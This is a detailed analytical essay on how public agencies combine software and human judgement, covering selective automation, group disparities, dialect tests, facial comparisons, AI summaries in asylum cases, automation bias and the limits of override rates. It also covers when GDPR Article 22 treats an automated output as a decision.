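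The improvement had two causes. The algorithm's errors were concentrated in a small set of photographs, which doctors could read instead. Each photograph the algorithm handled also freed a doctor to give a second opinion on another. In the example of 100 cases, if caseworkers no longer read the easy cases, three of them could read each hard one. If each reader were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and total errors would fall from 4.4 to about 2.2. Real readers tend to get the same cases wrong, so the gain would be smaller. The Swedish MASAI trial used a milder form of this approach, with one radiologist reading some mammograms and two reading others.

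People may object more to a machine's error than to a person's, so Raghu and colleagues' formula multiplies the algorithm's errors by a penalty. In the example, letting the model take the easy cases is the better choice unless the agency treats an error by the model as more than two and a half times as bad as one by a caseworker. In the eye study, the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so a higher penalty would not have been a reason to take those away from it.

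Okati and colleagues added that a model trained to decide every case may not be the best one to use when people will decide some of them. Training it to reduce errors on hard cases, which people will decide anyway, can make it less accurate on the rest. Their method alternates between choosing which cases the model should keep and retraining it on those cases. In experiments on content moderation and scientific discovery, it outperformed several earlier methods.

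Nobody knows in advance whether the model or a person will be wrong about a new case, so another model has to predict it from past cases. That requires a record of the correct answers for those cases. For the eye photographs, the researchers had grades from several doctors for each image. An immigration department has nothing comparable for visitors it refused, because nobody can find out whether they would have left on time.

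If the department treated its officers' past decisions as the correct answers, the officers would by definition never have been wrong. The calculation could then show where the software agrees with them, but not where it does better.

### Handing over the case or giving advice

In the simplest version of algorithmic triage, people judge the hard cases alone. An agency could also show them the model's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists to test whether seeing the prediction improves people's judgments.

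The predictions did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although these were based largely on the same image the radiologists had seen. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists could avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give a case to either the software or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the software's help.

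*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared the options again in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants again responded too little to the software's predictions, and they put in less effort when its confidence was high. The best policy let the software decide those high-confidence cases and left the uncertain ones to people, who were shown its prediction. Most of the benefit came from the automation, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

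These results favour selective automation over advice where accuracy is the only aim and somebody can check the answers. Fact-checking statements online carries little risk for the person judged, and a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody. An agency that may not let software refuse anyone can automate only its approvals. A caseworker still has to decide the possible refusals, with or without advice from the software.

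### When the uncertain cases come from one group

A model is usually less certain about people who resemble few of its past cases. If software approves only the applicants it is confident about, members of small or unusual groups will more often have to wait for a caseworker.

Suppose that 900 applicants belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and that all of them qualify. The software immediately approves the applicants it classifies with high confidence, who make up 80% of the majority but only 30% of the minority. The rest go to caseworkers, who take six months and wrongly refuse 5% of them.

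| | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 720 | 30 |
| Caseworkers decide | 180 | 70 |
| Average wait | 1.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Share wrongly refused | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Minority applicants wait three and a half times as long on average as other applicants and are three and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused, even though the software has refused nobody and the caseworkers treat both groups alike. These differences come entirely from the threshold, which is the same for everyone.

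This can happen without a statistical confidence score, as it does in Norway. In July 2025, the *Guide to waiting time for applications for Norwegian citizenship* from the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration (UDI) said UDI was processing Somali applicants who had met the police in January 2022 or earlier. They had waited about three and a half years, compared with the usual three months for a fully automatic decision. Norwegian authorities can't verify Somali identity documents because Somalia has had no functioning central government since 1991. A case officer therefore has to assess identity in nearly every Somali case, and the system can settle very few.

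Somali applicants would probably have waited longer than others even without automation, because it did not create the problem with their documents. Automation may have helped them by leaving case officers with fewer simple applications, but it widened the gap in waiting times between them and applicants whose data the system can check. According to UDI's *Why can the waiting time change?*, the system also does not process anyone who applies without a permanent residence permit.

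Changes in the law or its interpretation can also move a whole group of cases between automated and manual handling. In 2025, a new instruction on one section of the Norwegian Nationality Act allowed the system to settle more applications from citizens of the European Economic Area. That year the system settled a smaller share of Syrian applications, and because there were many of these, the overall rate of automation fell.

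In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine a related arrangement under British discrimination law, in which a person always decides and the software withholds its prediction when its confidence is below a threshold. They cite research showing that withholding predictions this way can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and can even lower accuracy for the group whose predictions were already least accurate.

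Withholding a model's doubtful predictions improves its accuracy on the remaining cases only if it is wrong more often when it is doubtful than when it is confident. Suppose it makes 20 errors in 100 cases from one group, and 15 of those errors are in the 60 cases about which it is confident. Withholding the other 40 predictions lowers its accuracy from 80% to 75%. With selective automation, those 15 people would receive a wrong decision that no caseworker had seen.

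Sargeant and colleagues conclude that withholding uncertain predictions is not a lawful solution in Britain, although it is popular in technical research. They prefer to show the caseworker the prediction with a warning about its low confidence, but acknowledge that this could also lead to unlawful discrimination and that people find confidence scores hard to interpret. Their legal conclusion does not automatically apply to software that decides alone, but such software raises the same underlying problem, because in both arrangements a single threshold determines which kind of treatment each person gets.

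An agency could try to correct the imbalance by setting a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. Sargeant and colleagues warn that explicitly treating groups differently in this way may itself be direct discrimination. The lower threshold would also let through more wrong approvals if the model really is less reliable for that group.

The agency can leave the threshold unchanged and assign more staff to the slow queue. UDI did this in 2025, when it made an extra effort on Somali citizenship cases and gave priority to the oldest applications. By the end of the year it had halved the number of Somali applicants waiting, even though the system still could not check their documents.

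## Advising the person who decides

When software only advises, its mistakes harm an applicant only if the caseworker adopts them. Advice is therefore safer than triage if caseworkers usually notice bad advice, which depends partly on the form the advice takes.

### Scores, recommendations, summaries and evidence

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls a hotline to report possible child neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. The worker has the caller's account, the county's records on the family, and a score from 1 to 20 that a program calculates from those records. The score predicts whether the child will later be removed from home or reported again (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The score comes without reasons, so a worker who sees a 17 can't tell which records produced it.

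A recommendation goes further than a score by proposing a course of action. In Allegheny, if the score for removal from home reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker who wants to close the report without an investigation must persuade a supervisor to approve it. At a lower score, such as 15, a worker who doubts the score can simply give it less weight.

Even a summary that contains no opinion about the case influences which facts the caseworker has in mind when deciding. An output used as evidence is a claim about one particular fact, such as which dialect an applicant speaks. The caseworker often cannot check this claim, because the software is mainly useful to officials who cannot recognise the dialect themselves.

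### A dialect test in the asylum file

Germany's asylum office, BAMF, uses dialect recognition software called DIAS. Applicants spend about two minutes describing a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with its language model, calculates how probable each dialect is and produces a report. BAMF's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, an internal instruction, provides for the test when applicants have no valid passport, or when officials doubt their documents or their account of where they come from. According to the instruction, the result can help to confirm or disprove the applicant's stated country of origin.

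In November 2026, the German government answered questions from members of parliament about DIAS, the dialect recognition software used by the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. In its answer, published in the Bundestag's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), the government described the result as a pointer that helps officials choose questions for the asylum interview but can neither confirm nor refute what the applicant has told them. Used this way, DIAS is an interview aid, and applicants can explain an odd result in person. But if an official later cites the result as a reason for refusal, the official is using it as evidence. The members of parliament cited reports from practitioners and experts that the result often strongly influences the decision and that officials tend to regard such tools as infallible.

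The government's description is easier to defend statistically, because a contradictory result, like a fraud flag, is a better reason to ask questions than to refuse. Suppose 1,000 applicants say they are Syrian and 950 are telling the truth. If the software contradicts 10% of the truthful applicants and 80% of the others, it will contradict 95 truthful people and 40 untruthful ones. Even a correct result identifies a dialect, not a nationality, since people also speak Levantine Arabic in Lebanon and Jordan.

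BAMF stopped testing Pashto speakers in April 2023 to speed up its many Afghan cases, which suggests that officials could decide most of those cases without the test results. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) calls the office's digital tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. Germany nevertheless plans to use AI more widely in processing asylum claims, visas and residence permits, according to *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026).

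Palmiotto recounts how the British Home Office accused tens of thousands of foreign students of cheating in an English test, treating the results of an automated voice recognition system as proof. The Home Office cancelled visas, and detained and deported some of the students. Audits and experts later found that the system made many errors.

### The photographs in Barre and Hosh

Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh lost their refugee status in Canada largely because of photo comparisons. The government submitted their photographs next to those of two Kenyan students, and the tribunal found "great similarities". The women suspected that the border agency had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and asked how the comparisons had been made. The government replied that privacy law protected the details of its investigation. The tribunal accepted this and added that the agency would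 not have used Clearview because the company had stopped serving Canada in July 2020.

In *Barre v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Avvy Go of the Federal Court set the decision aside. The tribunal had not established what personal information the government was protecting, given that the only personal information disclosed belonged to the Kenyan students. It also had not asked when the comparisons were made. If the agency collected the photographs in 2016 and 2017, as the women argued, Clearview's departure in 2020 was irrelevant.

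Go also criticised how the tribunal had judged the faces. The tribunal had not explained which similarities went beyond those it attributed to the women's ethnic heritage, and in one photograph the hair and ears were covered. It had ignored signs that the students were real people with lives of their own, including an email in which one deferred her studies. Go sent the case back to a different panel.

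The court left open whether facial recognition software had compared the photographs, so its judgment is not a ruling against the technology, though it is easy to misread as one. Palmiotto and Gideon Christian, a law professor, both say that software made the comparison. Go reasoned that the women needed to know the method either way. If software had matched the photographs, its reliability for Black women was in doubt, and if an analyst had matched them, the tribunal still had to ask how.

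The women cited a study in which facial analysis software misjudged the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That is a reason to be suspicious of other facial software, but the study did not measure how often a program mistakes one Black woman for another.

Later cases show why it is important to ask for the method early. In the Federal Court case *Abdulle v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Nadia Saed Abdulle also suspected that facial recognition had been used. Christian reports in *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System* that she had not requested disclosure from the tribunal, and that the judge dismissed her argument as speculation. The border agency has told Christian that it does not use facial recognition in immigration enforcement, but a match can also come from another public body. In another case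 Christian describes, Ontario's transport ministry used facial recognition to match a refugee's driving licence photograph to another woman and passed the result to the immigration authorities.

The Federal Court's *Ali v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024) went further than Barre. The government's lawyer assured the tribunal that staff had compared the photographs by hand, and the tribunal concluded that the method was "not relevant to the case". Justice Battista disagreed and held that the government must disclose both the source of the evidence and the method behind it, because a refugee can lose so much in these proceedings and has so little recourse afterwards. An assurance from the opposing lawyer is not enough. Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali had pointed out that the Kenyan student had a scar above one eyebrow and he did not, but the tribunal had not mentioned the scar.

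EU law reaches a similar position on a different legal basis. According to Palmiotto, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires authorities to tell people what evidence they hold and let them comment on it before making a decision that significantly affects them. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the case about passenger records, the Court of Justice added that people must be able to understand the criteria and the program well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, they and the judges must be able to examine both.

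To use these rights well, an applicant whose dialect result looks wrong would presumably need, in addition to a copy of the report, the recording, the software's error rate for their dialect, and time to find a linguist before the official decides.

### What a summary leaves out

SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that officials do not tell asylum applicants about AI summaries of their interviews, and applicants cannot respond to a summary they do not know exists. The Home Office tested two language-model tools between May and December 2024. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries.

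The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases that officials handled with an interview summary and 95 that others handled without one. Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing the transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. These times come from officials' own logs. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found similar quality in both groups.

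But technical specialists had checked every summary before the officials saw it, and had removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. The trial therefore cannot show what happens when officials receive faulty summaries. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time.

Only 26 officials answered the evaluation's survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in it. Everyone interviewed denied that the summary had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but officials who never learned that the summary had left something out could not have reported the effect.

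A woman might mention only once in her interview, on page 31 of the transcript, that police came to her sister's house looking for her after she had fled. The official can check the transcript if the summary gives the wrong date for the visit, but has no date to check if the summary leaves the visit out. The summary still reads smoothly without it, and the official may conclude that nobody is looking for her and that she can safely go home.

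The summaries in the trial had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. References would help officials check what a summary says, but someone would still have to read the transcript to find facts it omits. The Home Office stresses that the summary does not replace any step in the process, but an official who still read every page with the same care would save little time.

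As a compromise, officials could read one transcript in ten before they see the summary, and list the facts that matter. If the full reading takes the usual 23 minutes, the department would keep nine tenths of the time that the summaries save. In 1,000 cases with the trial's fault rate, these checks would uncover about nine of the 90 faulty summaries. That would be enough to reveal a serious problem with the tool, but the checks would not help the applicants whose cases had the other 81.

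The search tool saved more time, an average of 37 minutes per case. Officials can check its output against the source, and they have to open the full country note before relying on it. A legal opinion reported by EIN objects that both tools "create new text" for the official instead of indexing what exists. The opinion was written for a campaign group, whose demands for an independent investigation and remedies for affected applicants are set out in Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026). The objection is sound regardless of those demands. An index can make a passage hard to find, but a summary can also change its wording, and in asylum cases small differences between two versions of a story can lead officials to disbelieve an applicant.

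### Three teachers and a low score

Psychologists first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether it also affects decisions in the public sector. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. They told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate.

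The researchers made the scores disagree with the written evaluations, so that the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation. Participants who dismissed her had followed the score against the other evidence.

In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. This tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The table shows how many participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

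| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it less often. Most participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The experiments therefore show no sign of automation bias, but they made bad advice unusually easy to spot, because the information that contradicted it was in a small table with two pieces of information about each of three people. A caseworker may have to find such a contradiction deep in a long file.

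The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the second row suggests. The difference in dismissal rates between the two surnames was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in one direction. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, 10.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch surname and 11.6% dismissed the one with the Moroccan surname.

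The pattern reversed among civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families, many with dual nationality, of fraud after an algorithm flagged them. The government resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey. That explanation is plausible, but civil servants also differ from other citizens in training and experience, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the scandal.

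### When the Allegheny scores were wrong

In Allegheny County, a software fault made it possible to study how hotline workers responded to incorrect scores in cases involving real families. The county introduced its tool in August 2016, and it later emerged that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which distorted the scores workers saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

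Before they had the tool, the workers sent investigators to 58% of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards to 71%. The share of all reports that led to an investigation stayed at around 45%, so the tool changed which families they chose.

They did not follow it blindly either. They investigated 66% of the families when the screen showed the mandatory label and 57% when it showed the label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of families with scores that were too low led to services, compared with 15% for the others.

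De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look at the original records, which contained the correct information, and that they had learned the job without a score. Someone hired after 2016 might not do as well. The study also defines a wrong score only as one that differs from what the model would have calculated with the right data, so a score that was correct in this sense could still be wrong about the child.

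### What an override rate hides

The Allegheny workers rejected 34% of the mandatory labels they saw. This override rate does not show whether they rejected the right ones, though an agency might quote such a rate to prove that its staff think for themselves. Two officials with the same override rate can have very different effects. Each official in the table receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

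| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 8 | 32 |

Official B does no better than someone rejecting recommendations at random, and makes more mistakes than someone who accepted all 100. A better measure uses two figures: the share of wrong advice a person rejects and the share of right advice they keep. Official A rejects 80% of the wrong advice and keeps 95% of the right advice, while Official B rejects 20% and keeps 80%.

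Whether a person improves on the software also depends on how often the software is wrong. An official who rejects 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice would reduce 20 errors in 100 recommendations to 16. If better software made only five errors in 100, the same official would catch three of them but reject nine or ten correct recommendations, and end up with about 12 errors. This official helps only if more than one recommendation in seven is wrong. As software improves, staff therefore have to overrule it more selectively, or their review will do more harm than good.

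To calculate the two figures, an agency has to know which advice was wrong. It could slip test files with known answers into the normal workload, or have a panel decide a sample of real cases without seeing the advice. Outcomes alone are not enough, because the agency learns little about the families it never visits.

Even these figures can be misleading if nobody knows what officials would have decided without advice. An official who agrees with a sound recommendation may have reached the same view independently. If officials record a judgement before they see the advice, the agency can count how often they then correct a mistake and how often they abandon a judgement that was right.

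### Advice from language models

The scores in these earlier studies came without reasons, but a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice on doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

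The doctors who received some faulty suggestions scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received good advice on all six cases, even though both groups had taken a course on using AI. The gap probably overstates how far the faulty advice misled the first group, because part of it may reflect good advice they did not get. A third group without any advice would have separated the two effects.

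*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Everett and colleagues, tested whether it matters if clinicians see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. Seventy clinicians diagnosed cases either with the model, in one of these two orders, or with conventional resources. Those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, those who saw it second 82%, and those without it 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 90%, so the clinicians had few errors to catch. Stronger models have since replaced those used in both experiments.

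### Before or after the first judgement

Advice given before a person reviews a case can save time by showing them where to look, but it can also influence how they interpret everything else. If the advice comes after they have made a first judgement, that judgement is independent, but they must do the full work without help.

In Germany's PRAIM study of breast cancer screening, software gave radiologists advice both before and after they judged a mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues reported on about 463,000 women in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as usual. The software marked some mammograms as normal before the reading. It classified a small number as highly suspicious but did not show this at first. If the radiologist then judged such a mammogram to be unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist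 to look again.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture. The alerts led to about 540 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or roughly 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 women screened with the software. The second radiologist would presumably have found some of those cancers anyway.

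Radiologists could also disagree with the advance label. When they had doubts about mammograms marked as normal and discussed them with colleagues, they recalled about 1,900 women and found 20 cancers. About one in 95 of those recalls found a cancer, compared with more than one in three after an alert. An override rate would have counted all 1,900 recalls as signs of independent judgement. The 20 women whose cancers were found would still have good reason to be glad they were recalled. The study could not count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

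BAMF could adapt the safety net to its dialect test by withholding the result until the official has interviewed the applicant and written down a first assessment. A contradictory result would then prompt a second interview. But the official could no longer use the result to prepare questions for the first interview, which is the German government's stated purpose for the test.

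## When data protection law treats an output as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights against some automated decisions. If a dialect result or a fraud flag counts as such a decision, the person concerned can ask for human intervention and contest the result. If it is only a step towards an official's decision, the person has only the GDPR's general rights, such as access to their data.

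### The test in Article 22

Article 22 restricts decisions about people that software makes alone, including decisions based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

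The GDPR does not define "decision" or "legal effects". Guidelines from European data protection regulators, as summarised by Palmiotto, give refusal of entry to a country as an example of a legal effect. An effect can be similarly significant if it changes someone's circumstances or choices considerably, lasts a long time, or excludes them from something. Favourable decisions probably also count. The parallel EU rule for law enforcement covers only "adverse" legal effects. Article 22 does not include that word, and Binns and Veale infer that it is therefore wider. On that reading, it covers Norway's automatic grants of citizenship.

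Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to very simple software. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, cites a rule that the lender Svea Ekonomi used to automatically exclude credit applicants because of their age. The Finnish data protection ombudsman applied Article 22 to that single rule in 2019.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 protects only people who invoke it. The CJEU ruled in SCHUFA that it is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

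- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Public agencies will usually need a law, because a benefit claimant has no contract with the state and can hardly refuse consent if the alternative is no benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. A fraud flag could therefore meet all three conditions of Article 22 and still be lawful.

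Even under an exception, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

The rest of the GDPR applies whether or not Article 22 does. Spain's data protection authority found in 2021 that Article 22 did not cover customer profiling at Caixabank, because bank employees used their own judgement when setting prices and granting credit. It still fined the bank €6 million, partly for failing to tell customers properly about the profiles.

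### When a person's involvement counts

A decision can be "solely automated" even if a person approves it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, concluded this from a review of European cases. The usual test is whether the reviewer has the power and knowledge to change the result, and it comes from the regulators' guidelines.

In May 2021, Portugal's data protection authority applied this standard to a system that flags cases for follow-up. A university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely they were to be cheating. The university argued that humans would make the decision, since professors would choose whether to investigate. The authority disagreed, because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and might therefore routinely approve the software's results.

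That was a prediction about a system not yet in use, and people do not always behave that way. The hotline workers in Allegheny County rejected a third of the mandatory labels they saw. But they could also consult the family's records and the caller's account, whereas a professor with only a score and no guidance would have had little basis for disagreeing with it.

Uber dismissed four drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud, and said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that Article 22 applied, because Uber could not show what those staff had done and the drivers had had no real opportunity to be heard. Italy's data protection authority had earlier rejected a different defence from the delivery company Foodinho, that its employees had set the software's parameters by hand. Nobody took part when the software applied those parameters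 to a particular rider.

Mike endorses a strict test proposed by the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, under which the organisation must show that a person intervened in the individual case in a way "that would have altered the outcome". On a literal reading, an official who studies a file for an hour and agrees with the software would fail this test. A more sensible test is whether the official could have reached a different result and had the time and information to do so.

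### Five complications

Article 22 is easiest to apply when one program makes one decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* raises five complications for processes with several stages.

A process can involve people and still handle some cases without any human input. Suppose a clinic's software sorts 1,000 referrals. A nurse reads the 300 it rates urgent and can change the rating, while the other 700 go straight onto a year-long waiting list. The clinic can truthfully say that a nurse takes part in its triage, but she never sees most of the referrals. Article 22 gives a right to each individual, so it seems best to apply the test patient by patient. The 700 patients whose referrals she never sees might then have its protection, even though the other 300 do not.

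It may also be unclear which step counts as the decision. Suppose software refers a benefit claim to a fraud team, a team leader approves a home visit, an inspector makes the visit and a caseworker decides whether to pay. Three people took part if the decision is whether to pay, but nobody did if it is the referral.

Another question is whether potential effects count, or only actual ones. One claimant might lose six weeks of payments while an official clears another with the same flag that afternoon. If only actual effects count, the agency cannot know when it flags a claimant whether Article 22 protects them. The GDPR's information duties suggest that potential effects count, because an organisation that collects data for such decisions must tell people the "envisaged consequences" when it collects the data, before any have occurred.

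An early automated step can also rule out an outcome that no later human input can restore. Suppose software at a job centre places a woman in a group that is not eligible for retraining. A counsellor then interviews her for an hour and chooses freely among the remaining kinds of support, but cannot offer her the retraining she needs.

Finally, focusing on the last step can hide how much earlier steps matter, even when every outcome remains possible. In her review for Jotwell, Hildebrandt calls this perhaps the most significant of the five problems. Officers using the British visa streaming tool could grant or refuse any application, but their targets allowed about 6 minutes for an application rated green and 18 for one rated red. A judge who asked only whether the officer was free to decide would get the same answer in both cases. According to *automated decision making or automated decision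 execution*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, courts and regulators mostly look at the final stage.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic situations. In SCHUFA, the CJEU had to determine where the decision is.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

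The CJEU rejected that last argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The judgment changed the point at which the test considers human involvement. The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision. Software alone had produced the score, so the "solely automated" condition was met, and the court did not ask whether the bank's staff had reviewed the score meaningfully. The bank's use of the score mattered only for the last condition, the effect on OQ.

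The CJEU's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory. OQ would then be unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made an automated decision, or from the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer argued for a broad reading of "decision" but acknowledged the objection that the word "solely" has no purpose if every automated step counts. The CJEU's approach partly meets this objection, because a score that a bank consults but often disregards would not have a determining role. But courts must still decide how much reliance is enough.

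Mike takes the judgment to cover any automated assessment that significantly shapes a later outcome. That is broader than the CJEU's ruling, which concerned a score that almost always led to refusal. The CJEU took this fact from the German court's description, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court then had to establish whether the scores had actually played a determining role in the refusal.

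High agreement between scores and decisions would not be enough to show that the decisions rely on the scores. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes. The score then accounts for only about five refusals. To measure reliance, a court would need to know what the bank does when the score is missing or conflicts with other information.

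### From credit scores to queues and flags

Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but expects the idea of a determining role to be harder to apply outside banking, because the evidence about human discretion is less clear there. With the visa streaming tool, for example, officers in Croydon refused 51% of applications rated red, so a red rating did not settle the outcome as a low credit score did in SCHUFA. They granted 96% of those rated green, which looks more like the bank's reliance on the score, but most of those applicants may have deserved a visa anyway.

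Assigning a case to a queue might also count as a decision, whatever the official later decides. Software alone chooses the queue, so the answer depends on whether the assignment affects the person significantly enough. The closest cases involve work platforms. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's automatic allocation of rides did not affect drivers significantly enough, because the economic effects were only short-term. Italy's data protection authority reached the opposite conclusion about Deliveroo, whose software ranked riders and so determined who could work at the busiest times. The ranking affected what riders earned, even though no single shift was decisive.

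Mike reconciles these rulings by distinguishing a missed opportunity from a judgement that changes a person's standing. A driver who misses one ride can get the next, whereas a rider with a low rank will repeatedly get worse shifts. On this view, a risk rating that stays on an applicant's file is more likely to count as a decision than a one-off place in a slow queue. The distinction works well for people who use a platform every day, but less well for someone who needs something only once, because a patient put in the wrong emergency queue may die even if the error doesn't change their standing in any lasting way.

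Mike also applies this reasoning to AMAS, software that Austria's employment service used to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The inputs included age, gender, education, caring duties and health. Counsellors concentrated intensive help on the middle group and gave less to the lowest. The Austrian data protection authority found the processing unlawful, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned this, ruling that legislation justified the processing in the public interest. Mike argues that placement in the lowest group is significant in any case, because it limits access to support and leaves a lasting record.

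When a system flags a case for follow-up, the next decision is whether to investigate. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, the system flagged 650 people. If the agency visits all of them without reading their files, the flag determines who gets a visit. If an official first clears 408 of them, as in the version with a reviewer, only 37% of flags lead to a visit, and it is much harder to argue that the flag is itself the decision.

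The effect must also be significant, and Dutch courts have differed on what qualifies. The Amsterdam court held that Uber's temporary suspensions after fraud signals fell outside Article 22 because they were reversible, while the court in the SyRI case held that a risk report did significantly affect the person. Frequency may matter too. Uber's competitor Ola automatically imposed fines that could each be modest, but the Amsterdam court found that they significantly affected drivers. Someone whose age and address fit a fraud profile may be flagged every year, and the repeated checks may become a lasting burden even if a single check would only be a nuisance.

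Even if Article 22 can cover flags, it would not cover every unfair arrangement. The officials who selected Dutch students for home visits had a real choice among the names on the list, so the selection was probably not solely automated. But their choices widened the disparity that the risk profile had created.

### What the person can learn

People subject to an Article 22 decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), another case about an automated credit assessment. According to Mike, the organisation must explain the logic concisely and intelligibly, mainly so that people can use their rights to express a view and contest the decision.

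A list of the data used is therefore not enough, nor is a formula the person cannot understand. The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell a student that her risk score would have fallen below the threshold if she had lived 20 kilometres from her parents instead of two. She could then check whether the agency had the right address, or explain why she lives nearby.

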